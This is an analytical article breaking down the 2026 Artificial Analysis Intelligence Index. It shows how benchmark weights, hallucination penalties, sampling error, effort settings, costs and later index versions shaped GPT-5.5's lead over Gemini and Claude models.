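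Hallucination rates still varied widely in late 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October, the rates for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were 11% and 4%, both at high effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results also list the Gemini figures.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from April, because version 1.1 of the test has a different set of 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 public ones, corrected others and added new ones. Removing easy questions lowers accuracy but should hardly affect the hallucination rate, which excludes right answers. The new questions could raise or lower it, as could the new grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in August. A fall from 86% to 59% is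 large enough that OpenAI's models probably guess less than in April, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The new results also don't settle the argument about penalties. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54. Together with its 11% rate, that score implies that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right but has a net score of 46, so it must get about 22% wrong. With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested, their scores would be almost equal.

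## Which tests produce the three-point lead

GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview because of one test, GDPval-AA. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 was spread over many tests, and was largest on command-line jobs, following exact instructions, and physics. Against both models, it lost between two and three index points by guessing on AA-Omniscience.

### The scores behind the calculation

Each test contributes its weight times the difference between the two models' scores. If s is GPT-5.5's score on a test, r the rival's and w the weight, then

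lead = w₁(s₁ − r₁) + w₂(s₂ − r₂) + … + w₁₀(s₁₀ − r₁₀)

GPT-5.5 scored 60.6 on Terminal-Bench Hard, and Opus 4.7 scored 51.5. The test counts for one sixth of the index, so the 9.1-point difference adds 1.52 points to GPT-5.5's lead.

Most of the rivals' scores come from one aggregator's pages, titled *Claude Opus 4.7 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)*, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* and *GPT-5.4 (xhigh)*. The pages copy Artificial Analysis's data from before the regrading, and their index values of 57.3, 57.2 and 56.8 match those the firm published in April. MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026), a June leaderboard, gives the same scores as those used here for all four models on that test.

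The calculation uses GPT-5.5's results at high effort as substitute scores for SciCode, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam. For τ²-Bench Telecom, the substitute is 94.1%, which is GPT-5.4's 87.1% plus the seven-point gain that Artificial Analysis announced. The calculation converts GDPval-AA ratings with the formula (rating − 500) / 2,000.

With these inputs, the weights reproduce the published totals closely.

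| Model | Calculated index | Published index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60.0 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 57.27 | 57.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.1 | 57.2 |

Within the Agents category, GDPval-AA must have had twice the weight of τ²-Bench Telecom, or one sixth of the whole index. If the two had counted equally, Opus 4.7 would have scored 58.4 and Gemini 59.4, well above their published values.

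The step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 provides another check. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) lists the changes test by test, including a gain of 134 rating points on GDPval-AA and a 25-point drop in the hallucination rate. The weighted changes add up to 4.3 index points, compared with the four-point gain the firm reported.

### Against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview

| Test | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Gemini | Contribution to the lead |
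|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 1/6 | 64.25 | 40.8 | +3.91 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 1/6 | 60.6 | 53.8 | +1.13 |
| CritPt | 1/16 | 27.1 | 17.7 | +0.59 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 1/16 | 57 | 55 | +0.13 |
| AA-LCR | 1/16 | 73.3 (high) | 72.7 | +0.04 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1/16 | 93.5 | 94.1 | −0.04 |
| IFBench | 1/16 | 75.9 | 77.1 | −0.08 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 1/12 | 94.1 (estimate) | 95.6 | −0.13 |
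| Humanity's Last Exam | 1/8 | 43.0 (high) | 44.7 | −0.21 |
| SciCode | 1/12 | 55.9 (high) | 58.9 | −0.25 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 1/16 | 14 | 50 | −2.25 |
| **Total** | 1 | 60.0 | 57.1 | **+2.84** |

Because GPT-5.5's published score is rounded, its lead could be from 2.3 to 3.3 points. The calculated lead of 2.84 points is near the middle of that range.

GPT-5.5's advantage of about 470 rating points on GDPval-AA adds 3.9 index points, more than its whole lead. On the other nine tests combined, it was 1.1 points behind. It gained 1.7 points on Terminal-Bench Hard and CritPt but lost more than that from wrong guesses alone.

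The GDPval-AA gap is the only one in the table large enough to explain GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini. With all other results unchanged, the two models would have tied if GPT-5.5's GDPval-AA rating had been about 130 points above Gemini's instead of 470. A 130-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 would win about 68% of direct comparisons, compared with 94% for a 470-point gap.

The size of this contribution depends on an arbitrary conversion. Artificial Analysis maps a range of 2,000 rating points onto a scale from 0 to 100, and nothing about office work makes 2,000 the right range. If it had used 3,000 instead, GDPval-AA would have contributed 2.6 points, and GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini would have been about 1.5 points. The lead would have disappeared only with a range above 7,300, which is too large to be a sensible choice.

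Gemini scored higher on six of the eleven lines in the table, but five of those six differences together reduce GPT-5.5's lead by only 0.7 points. On most of these five, the two models were within two points of each other, so which one came first has little effect on the index.

### Against Claude Opus 4.7

| Test | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 1/6 | 60.6 | 51.5 | +1.52 |
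| IFBench | 1/16 | 75.9 | 58.6 | +1.08 |
| CritPt | 1/16 | 27.1 | 12.0 | +0.94 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 1/16 | 57 | 45.7 | +0.71 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 1/12 | 94.1 (estimate) | 88.6 | +0.46 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1/8 | 43.0 (high) | 39.6 | +0.43 |
| GDPval-AA | 1/6 | 64.25 | 62.63 | +0.27 |
| AA-LCR | 1/16 | 73.3 (high) | 70.3 | +0.19 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1/16 | 93.5 | 91.4 | +0.13 |
| SciCode | 1/12 | 55.9 (high) | 54.5 | +0.12 |
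| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 1/16 | 14 | 64 | −3.13 |
| **Total** | 1 | 60.0 | 57.27 | **+2.71** |

(The lines add up to 2.72 because of rounding.) This total also fits the published lead of 2.2 to 3.2 points.

GDPval-AA, which tests office work, contributes only 0.27 points, about a tenth of GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7. The difference between the two models' ratings on it was small enough to be due to chance, and if they had tied, GPT-5.5 would still have led by about 2.4 points.

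Terminal-Bench Hard contributes the most to the lead. GPT-5.5 had twelve more successes than Opus 4.7 in 132 attempts, equivalent to solving four more of the 44 tasks every time. Opus 4.7 was seventh in MEO Advisors' ranking, just behind GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

IFBench has a weight of only one sixteenth, but it adds about one point to the lead because GPT-5.5 scored 17 points higher than Opus 4.7. If the two models had tied on it, the lead would have been 1.6 points. This part of the lead is less impressive than the others because the skill IFBench tests is narrow and easy to train.

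GPT-5.5 leads on every line in this table except the hallucination half of AA-Omniscience. The other ten lines add 5.8 points to its lead, and the hallucination line offsets more than half of that gain. The three-point lead is therefore the difference between a fairly large advantage in most areas and one large weakness, rather than a modest advantage across the board.

### Against GPT-5.4

The table for GPT-5.4 is missing its CritPt score and both halves of its AA-Omniscience score. If GPT-5.5's total is 60.0 and GPT-5.4's is 56.8, the combined contribution of the missing scores must be whatever remains after counting the other eight tests.

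| Test | Weight | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 1/6 | 64.25 | 58.7 | +0.93 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 1/12 | 94.1 (estimate) | 87.1 | +0.58 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 1/6 | 60.6 | 57.6 | +0.50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1/8 | 43.0 (high) | 41.6 | +0.18 |
| IFBench | 1/16 | 75.9 | 73.9 | +0.13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1/16 | 93.5 | 92.0 | +0.09 |
| AA-LCR | 1/16 | 73.3 (high) | 74.0 | −0.04 |
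| SciCode | 1/12 | 55.9 (high) | 56.6 | −0.06 |
| AA-Omniscience and CritPt together | 3/16 | 98.1 (sum of three scores) | about 84 (by subtraction) | +0.88 |
| **Total** | 1 | 60.0 | 56.8 | **+3.18** |

This total can't serve as a check, since the last line is set to make it come out right, but we can check whether the last line is plausible. GPT-5.4's net score on AA-Omniscience was about 6. If its hallucination rate was between 86% and 90%, the two halves of that test add 0.5 to 0.7 points to GPT-5.5's lead, and GPT-5.4's CritPt score must have been between 20% and 24%. That falls between Gemini's 17.7% and GPT-5.5's 27.1%, about where one would expect it. The result also depends on GPT-5.4's GDPval-AA rating. The table uses the April rating of 1,674, but the index may still have been using a slightly different rating from March.

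About two thirds of the improvement over GPT-5.4 comes from the three tests on which the model works as an agent. In its announcement, Artificial Analysis named AA-Omniscience and τ²-Bench Telecom as the tests with the largest gains, but the 14-point gain on AA-Omniscience is in net score, which the index doesn't use. AA-Omniscience added less to the index than GDPval-AA, which has a higher weight and on which GPT-5.5 gained five or six points.

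If GPT-5.5 did no better at xhigh effort than at high, GPT-5.4 led it by two of 300 attempts on AA-LCR and about two of 288 steps on SciCode. GPT-5.4 is therefore a good candidate for the unnamed OpenAI model that beat GPT-5.5 on AA-LCR.

IFBench is more likely than SciCode to be one of the tests on which GPT-5.5 came second to Gemini, because GPT-5.4 scored between the two models on SciCode, which would have put GPT-5.5 third. Grok 4.20 scored higher than both GPT-5.5 and Gemini on IFBench, but Artificial Analysis still credited Google with the lead there on 17 April, apparently because it was comparing only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

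### What the wrong guesses cost

GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% lowered its index score by 2.25 points relative to Gemini and 3.13 relative to Opus 4.7, a larger loss than from any other line in the tables comparing it with those two models. Relative to GPT-5.4, its hallucination rate did not lower its score and probably raised it by up to a quarter of a point.

These figures slightly overstate how much guessing lowered GPT-5.5's index score, because some of the guesses were right and raised its accuracy. If GPT-5.5 had declined to answer often enough to match Opus 4.7's hallucination rate of 36%, and had lost five points of accuracy as a result, the lower accuracy would have taken away 0.3 index points and the lower hallucination rate would have added 3.1. GPT-5.5 would then have scored about 62.8, more than five points ahead of every rival.

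Anthropic had just made this kind of change with Opus 4.7. The model attempted 70% of the questions, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6, and its accuracy stayed the same. Artificial Analysis put its hallucination rate at 36%, down from 61%. That rate has a weight of one sixteenth in the index, so the drop alone added 1.6 points, more than a third of the gain that brought Opus 4.7 level with Gemini and GPT-5.4.

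A model can gain as much on the index from saying "I don't know" more often as from a ten-point improvement at command-line work, which is a little odd. Users who rely on a model for facts may well agree with that weighting, but those who want one mainly for programming probably would not.

### The lead under other weights

The weights are Artificial Analysis's judgment about what matters, so the table shows how much GPT-5.5's lead changes under different weights. It gives the lead with all ten tests weighted equally, and then with each test left out in turn. When a test is left out, the other weights increase in proportion so that they still add up to 1.

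| Weights | Lead over Gemini | Lead over Opus 4.7 | Lead over GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Ten equal weights | 1.5 | 3.9 | about 2.9 |
| Without GDPval-AA | **−1.3** | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Without Terminal-Bench Hard | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Without τ²-Bench Telecom | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Without SciCode | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Without AA-Omniscience | 5.7 | 5.9 | about 3.0 |
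| Without AA-LCR | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Without IFBench | 3.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Without Humanity's Last Exam | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Without GPQA Diamond | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Without CritPt | 2.4 | 1.9 | about 3.1 |

GPT-5.5 loses first place only in the row that leaves out GDPval-AA, where Gemini leads by 60.4 points to 59.1. If the other tests keep the same weights relative to one another, GPT-5.5 stays ahead as long as GDPval-AA makes up more than about 5% of the index.

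If all ten tests had equal weight, GPT-5.5 would still be first, but the three models tied at 57 would have different scores. Gemini would score 60.8, GPT-5.4 about 59.4 and Opus 4.7 58.4. The tie is therefore partly a result of the index's weights. Equal weights help Gemini because they cut the share of GDPval-AA, its worst test relative to the others, from 16.7% to 10%.

GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 on all ten tests except AA-Omniscience, so Opus 4.7 can't overtake it in any of these rows. Opus 4.7 would lead GPT-5.5 if the weight of the hallucination rate rose from 6.25% to more than about 11%. Gemini would lead GPT-5.5 if that weight rose to more than about 13%.

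GPT-5.5's lead therefore depends more on how the index counts AA-Omniscience than on the weights of most other tests. If the index had used only accuracy from that test, GPT-5.5 would have led Gemini by 5.2 points and Opus 4.7 by 6.5. If it had used only the hallucination rate, GPT-5.5 would have led Gemini by just 0.5 points and trailed Opus 4.7 by 1.1. With the net score, GPT-5.5 would have led Gemini by 3.3 points and Opus 4.7 by 4.4.

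A user with particular needs could also reweight whole categories. GPT-5.5 led both Gemini and Opus 4.7 in Agents, Coding and Scientific Reasoning, but in General it trailed Gemini by 8.7 points and Opus 4.7 by 4.6. Gemini would have a higher total than GPT-5.5 if General had more than about 44% of the weight, and Opus 4.7 would overtake GPT-5.5 at about 53%. Such weights would be unusual, but they could make sense for someone who mostly asks factual questions.

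### How much depends on the choice of tasks

Some of the tests have few tasks, and another set of tasks of the same kind would have given different scores. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such set to another. For a test with n tasks and a success rate p, it is at most about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

GPT-5.5 scored 60.6% on the 44 tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, with a standard error of 7.4 points, or about three tasks. The test makes up one sixth of the index, so it alone adds a standard error of 1.2 points to the index score.

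| Test | Tasks or questions | Standard error on the test | Standard error in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 44 | 7.4 | 1.23 |
| CritPt | 70 | 5.3 | 0.33 |
| AA-LCR | 100 | 4.4 | 0.28 |
| SciCode | 288 steps | 2.9 | 0.24 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 114 | 2.2 | 0.18 |
| IFBench | 294 | 2.5 | 0.16 |
| GDPval-AA | 220 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.8 | 0.11 |
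| AA-Omniscience, each half | 6,000 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.04 |

(The figure for GDPval-AA comes from the margins on Artificial Analysis's June leaderboard and may be too low.)

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives a standard error of 1.4 index points. Terminal-Bench Hard accounts for about 80% of the variance. The other nine tests together would have a standard error of 0.6 index points.

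The real error is somewhat larger because some tasks are related. Terminal-Bench Hard has several pairs of similar tasks, and SciCode's 288 steps come from far fewer problems. A model that misunderstands a SciCode problem will probably fail several of its steps, so the steps provide less information than 288 separate questions would.

### Why more attempts don't solve the problem

Attempting each of the 44 tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard three times gives less information about how a model would do on similar tasks than attempting 132 different tasks once. A model that always solves 26 of the 44 tasks and always fails the other 18 will score 59% however often Artificial Analysis repeats the test. It might solve 23 or 29 of another 44 tasks of the same kind, and repeating the first set doesn't measure that variation.

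Real models are less consistent, so repeats help to some extent. Let B be how much a model's chance of success varies between tasks, W the average variance between attempts at the same task, and k the number of attempts per task. Then

standard error = √((B + W/k) / n)

B and W add up to p(1 − p), or about 0.24 here. If they are equally large, the standard error is 7.4 points with one attempt per task, 6.0 with three and 5.2 with an unlimited number. More attempts reduce only W/k, so reducing B/n requires more tasks.

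These figures overstate the uncertainty in the gap between two models, because both models attempt the same tasks. If the 44 tasks happen to be unusually hard, both scores fall, but the gap between them changes much less.

A hypothetical breakdown of the result against Opus 4.7 shows the effect of giving both models the same tasks. Suppose the models get the same result on 36 of the 44 tasks, GPT-5.5 alone solves six, and Opus 4.7 alone solves two. GPT-5.5 then leads by four tasks, or 9.1 points, which matches the actual gap. The standard error of this gap is 6.3 points and depends mainly on the eight tasks where the models differ. If each model had attempted its own random set of 44 tasks, the standard error would have been 10.5 points.

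The same reasoning applies to the whole index. The size of the effect depends on the correlation between the two models' results from task to task, measured here from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect agreement). Without task-by-task results for all the tests, one can only try several values for this correlation.

| Correlation between the two models' results | Standard error of the index gap |
|---|---|
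| 0 | about 1.9 |
| 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| 0.7 | about 1.1 |

Two strong models usually do poorly on the same tasks, so assuming zero correlation between their scores overstates the uncertainty in the lead. With a correlation of 0.5, GPT-5.5's 2.7-point lead over Opus 4.7 is about two standard errors, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-5.5 would probably also lead on a new set of tasks, though its lead could plausibly be one point or five.

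The leads over Gemini and Opus 4.7 are about the same size, but the lead over Opus 4.7 is more exposed to this kind of error. GDPval-AA contributes 3.9 points to the lead over Gemini, with a margin of error of only about 0.3, so a different sample of assignments would be unlikely to remove that contribution. The judge model and the weight given to office work are better grounds for questioning that lead. Terminal-Bench Hard makes the largest contribution to the lead over Opus 4.7, at 1.5 points, but the margin of error is about two points either way even in the favourable example above.

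### The margin that Artificial Analysis states

In April, Artificial Analysis again gave a 95% confidence interval of ±1 point without explaining what it covers. As in January, the interval probably reflects only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. The firm advised readers to treat Opus 4.7, Gemini and GPT-5.4 as tied, even though Opus 4.7 was narrowly first.

An interval of ±1 is plausible for repeated runs. If half the variance on Terminal-Bench Hard comes from chance differences between attempts at the same task, three attempts at each of the 44 tasks give a standard error of 0.5 index points. That test alone would then produce a 95% interval of ±1.0, and the other tests would widen it slightly.

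When two scores each have a margin of ±1, their difference has a margin of about ±1.4. GPT-5.5's lead over each of its three rivals is larger than that, even at the lowest values rounding allows: 2.2 points over Opus 4.7, 2.3 over Gemini and 2.7 over GPT-5.4. Another run of the same ten tests would therefore almost certainly have put GPT-5.5 first again.

The choice of tasks is a separate and larger source of error. It gives GPT-5.5's score a standard error of 1.4 points, or a 95% interval of about ±2.7. This interval matters to a buyer who wants to know how the model will do on work that resembles the tests but isn't in them. The narrower interval shows only whether GPT-5.5 really did better on these particular tasks.

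## The lead under other effort settings, index versions and testers

GPT-5.5 led the index only at its two highest effort settings. At medium effort it scored 56.7, slightly below each of the three models it beat at xhigh. When Artificial Analysis changed the tests in June, GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview roughly tripled, while its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have halved.

### Where extra effort helps

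On 28 May, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 61.4, 1.2 points more than GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort. GPT-5.5's April score of 60 was therefore about 60.2 before rounding. That put it 2.9 points ahead of Opus 4.7, 3.0 ahead of Gemini and 3.4 ahead of GPT-5.4. At high effort, GPT-5.5 scored 58.9, and its leads over the same models were 1.6, 1.7 and 2.1 points.

The medium and high scores in the table come from Design for Online and *GPT-5.5 (high)*. The GDPval-AA ratings are the ones Artificial Analysis listed on 3 June. The last two columns show each gain multiplied by the test's weight in the index.

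| Test | Medium | High | xhigh | Index points gained, medium to high | Index points gained, high to xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (rating) | 1650 | 1755 | 1769 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 57.6 | 59.8 | 60.6 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 40.6 | 43.0 | missing | 0.30 | – |
| SciCode | 53.5 | 55.9 | missing | 0.20 | – |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 91.8 | 93.0 | 94.1 (estimate) | 0.10 | 0.09 |
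| AA-LCR | 72.3 | 73.3 | missing | 0.06 | – |
| IFBench | 71.0 | 71.6 | 75.9 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.6 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| **Whole index** | 56.7 | 58.9 | 60.2 | **2.2** | **1.3** |

Office work gained the most from the step from medium to high effort. Its rating rose by 105 points, which means that GPT-5.5 at high should beat itself at medium in about 65% of comparisons, and this test accounts for 0.9 of the 2.2 index points gained. The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 2.4 points, or about 52 questions. The Terminal-Bench Hard score also rose by about two points, but that is only three more successes in 132 attempts.

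The pattern was different on IFBench, where raising the effort from medium to high gained about two prompts out of 294 and raising it from high to xhigh gained about 13. Perhaps the model counts and checks the words in its draft only when it can reason at length. The xhigh score also comes from a later listing than the other two, so a rerun may account for part of the jump.

The eight tests in the table account for 2.0 points of the 2.2-point gain from medium to high effort, which leaves 0.2 for CritPt and AA-Omniscience. From high to xhigh, the tests with known scores account for only half of the gain, so the other half must come from CritPt, AA-Omniscience and the three tests with no xhigh score from April.

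GPT-5.5 at medium effort and Opus 4.7 at max effort are both listed at 57 in the rankings. At medium, GPT-5.5 did better on six of the seven tests for which Design for Online lists both models, leading by six points on Terminal-Bench Hard and twelve on IFBench. Opus 4.7 made up the difference on GDPval-AA, where its rating was about 100 points higher, and on AA-Omniscience, where it guessed far less.

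### What each setting costs

OpenAI doubled its price per token between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, to $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer tokens to complete the index, so Artificial Analysis found that the cost of running it rose by only about 20%.

The firm also published approximate costs for running the whole index on several models. For GPT-5.5 at xhigh, it said only that the run was 30% cheaper than Opus 4.7's, so the figures here for the two xhigh models are derived.

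| Model and setting | Intelligence Index (v4.0) | Cost to run the index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | about $900 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 56.7 | about $1,200 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 56.8 | about $2,800 (derived) |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60.2 | about $3,400 (derived) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 57.3 | about $4,800 |

GPT-5.5 at low effort scored roughly the same as Opus 4.7 with reasoning switched off, but cost about $500 compared with about $1,000. At every level where the two companies' scores matched, OpenAI's model cost half as much as Anthropic's or less.

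Raising GPT-5.5's effort setting from medium to xhigh added the last 3.5 points but nearly tripled the cost. Responses also took longer to start. In November, Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 39 seconds before the first word of an answer at xhigh, compared with 13 at high and 6 at medium.

A customer would probably pay less than these costs for the same work, because providers discount text they have recently processed, such as the transcript an agent resends at every step. Artificial Analysis only began including that discount in its cost figures in June.

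### Is it fair to compare top settings?

Comparing every model at its top setting shows how well each can do when cost and time don't matter. There is no obvious alternative, since the companies' lower settings don't match either. But a developer can move up the ranking simply by offering a setting that costs more to run.

This objection does little to weaken GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7. Anthropic's model had the larger budget, about $4,800 compared with $3,400 for GPT-5.5, but scored 2.9 points lower. Any cap on spending would either leave that lead unchanged or widen it.

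This point is stronger for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which cost about a quarter as much as GPT-5.5 at xhigh. With a budget of $1,200, a buyer would have got 57.2 from Gemini and 56.7 from GPT-5.5. That half-point difference is within the margin of error, so it is fair to say the two were level and Gemini was cheaper.

Cost is an imperfect measure too, because Google could have set a low price for a model that needs just as much computation. Working time doesn't depend on pricing, and GPT-5.5 used more of that as well. In June, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 at xhigh averaged 3.7 minutes per task, compared with 1.6 for Gemini and 6.4 for Opus 4.8. So part of GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini came from thinking for longer, and nobody has shown what Gemini would have scored with as much time.

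### Harder agent tests in June

GPT-5.5 held first place for five weeks, until Opus 4.8 passed it on 28 May. Less than three weeks later, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.0 of the index with 4.1. Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Bench Banking and a revised GDPval-AA replaced the three older agent tests, and the combined weight of the agent tests rose from about 42% to 50%. The firm dropped IFBench because the test no longer separated the best models.

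GPT-5.5 scored 55 on the new version. The model hadn't changed, so the fall from 60 reflects harder tests. Opus 4.8 scored 56, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 but was not available to customers at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 46.

GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini had grown from three points to nine. The tests that stayed in the index can't have caused this. With the April scores and the new weights, GPT-5.5 is 1.2 points behind Gemini on them, mostly because of wrong guesses. The three agent tests must therefore have put GPT-5.5 ahead by about ten index points, which is an average lead of 20 points out of 100 on each test. Terminal-Bench probably contributed little of that, because the two models were only six points apart when Vals AI ran version 2.0. Most of it must come from the other two tests, which cover office work and banking calls.

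In April, GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini rested on GDPval-AA alone. Two months later, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini by a wider margin on a broader and harder set of agent tests. Gemini's weakness on GDPval-AA was therefore probably real, rather than an artifact of that test's Google judge or conversion formula.

The evidence for Opus 4.7 is weaker. AI Updates' *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), an aggregator page from 19 June, gives it 53.5, against 54.8 for GPT-5.5 and 55.7 for Opus 4.8. The page labels these scores as version 4.0, but the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scores round to the 55 and 56 that Artificial Analysis published for version 4.1, so the label must be wrong. More seriously, the page also gives 53.5 as Opus 4.7's score in a different ranking, so one of the two may be a copying error.

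The figure, which implies that GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 1.3 points, is at least believable. On the tests that stayed in the index, April scores and June weights give GPT-5.5 a lead of 0.6 points. It was also 4.7 points ahead in Vals AI's run of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which adds another 0.75 at a weight of 16%. The total is about 1.3 if the two models were about level on office work and banking. Removing IFBench alone would have cut GPT-5.5's April lead by about a point.

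GPT-5.5 probably still led Opus 4.7 after the tests changed, but its lead shrank so much that a different choice of tasks could easily reverse it.

### Office work with three judges

GDPval-AA v2 has the largest weight in version 4.1, at 20%. It uses the same 220 assignments, but each agent gets up to 250 turns instead of 100 and can give up early. Three leading models take turns as judge. Artificial Analysis also moved the scale so that a human professional's work has a rating of 1000.

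GPT-5.5 scored 1531 and Opus 4.8 scored 1638, a gap of 107 points, which implies that Opus 4.8 would win 65% of their comparisons. On the old version, with a single Google judge, the gap was 121 points and the implied win rate was 67%. The new version replaced the judge, more than doubled the turn limit and rebuilt the sandbox, yet the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic models barely changed. This is some reassurance about the April judge, but it doesn't settle the much closer contest with Opus 4.7.

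Measured against the human baseline, GPT-5.5's rating of 1531 implies that its work would beat a professional's in about 95% of comparisons. The human graders in OpenAI's own study rated the model's work as good or better in only 84.9%, even with every tie counted in its favour. The Elo formula may be unreliable over such a large gap. AI judges may also prefer AI work more often than people do, and a panel made up entirely of AI models wouldn't correct for that.

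### More private tests from September

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of the index on 4 September and raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, about double the earlier share, to make it harder for developers to train on the tests. The private tests were AA-Omniscience, CritPt and AA-Briefcase. AA-Briefcase, the firm's own test of office work, sets 91 tasks within simulated projects that last several weeks and come with thousands of files. The firm also added GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, and dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond.

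In April, private material made up just under 19% of the index. GPT-5.5 scored worse on it than its rivals, losing a combined 1.5 index points to Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience and CritPt, and about the same to Gemini. Its whole lead came from public tests. Guessing is a better explanation for this than memorised answers, because GPT-5.5 was ahead of both rivals on AA-Omniscience accuracy and CritPt physics, where a model has to know or work out something that isn't public.

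Version 4.3 followed later in September. Artificial Analysis moved to the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 and replaced the banking calls with AutomationBench-AA, in which agents carry out workflows across simulated business software. An agent gets partial credit for each objective it completes, but scores zero on a task if it breaks a single rule. All 657 tasks are private, and they brought the private share of the index to 45%.

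Version 5.0, in October, removed GDPval-AA, the test that had put GPT-5.5 ahead of Gemini. It also removed SciCode, AA-LCR and the original Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis's methodology gives no reason for removing GDPval-AA, but AA-Briefcase covers the same kind of work with tasks that developers can't see. Version 5.0.1, from November, only regraded CritPt. By then, none of the ten tests from April remained in the index in its original form.

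### The score of 38

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5 (Xhigh)*, the model's page as of late October, gives an index score of 38. The page doesn't name the index version, and the date isn't enough to identify it because the index changed at about that time. Sebastian Raschka (2026), who copies the firm's scores into a gallery of model designs, recorded version 4.3.2 on 24 October and had version 5.0 scores by 1 November.

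The page's list of tests is a better clue. Its first eleven entries match the eleven components of version 4.3, including the office tasks, long-document reasoning and scientific coding that version 5.0 removed. The tests that version 5.0 added appear later, among tests outside the index. The 38 is therefore almost certainly a score on version 4.3.2.

The fall from 55 to 38 again reflects the tests more than the model, but GPT-5.5 also fell relative to other models. The July scores in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

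| Model | Version 4.1 (June and July) | Version 4.3 (September and October) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 55 | 42 | −13 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 55 | 38 | −17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 51 | 38 | −13 |

In July, GPT-5.5 was level with Terra and four points ahead of Luna. On the later version of the index, it was four points behind Terra and level with Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Luna cost $0.18 per task, compared with $2.63 for GPT-5.5.

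Some of the extra fall could come from a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates ratings for the two office tests, which made up a quarter of the index. It made that change between the September scores and the October one. The rest probably comes from the new tests. GPT-5.5 may have been weaker on long projects and private tasks than its earlier scores suggested, or OpenAI may have trained the GPT-5.6 models specifically for that kind of work. We can't tell from the totals which of these explanations apply.

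They also do not show whether GPT-5.5 was still ahead of its April rivals. When Artificial Analysis introduced the September versions, it reported scores for newer models, and by October it had marked GPT-5.5 as deprecated. The firm also uses GPT-5.5 in another test, AA-Briefcase. It fixed that test's scale by setting GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000, and it uses GPT-5.5 at high effort as one of the three judges that check other models' work against the test's requirements.

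### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks without fixed weights. It rests on a statistical model in which each AI model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI fits the values to all known results together, so two models can be compared even if they haven't been run on the same tests. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

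| Model | Capabilities Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 |
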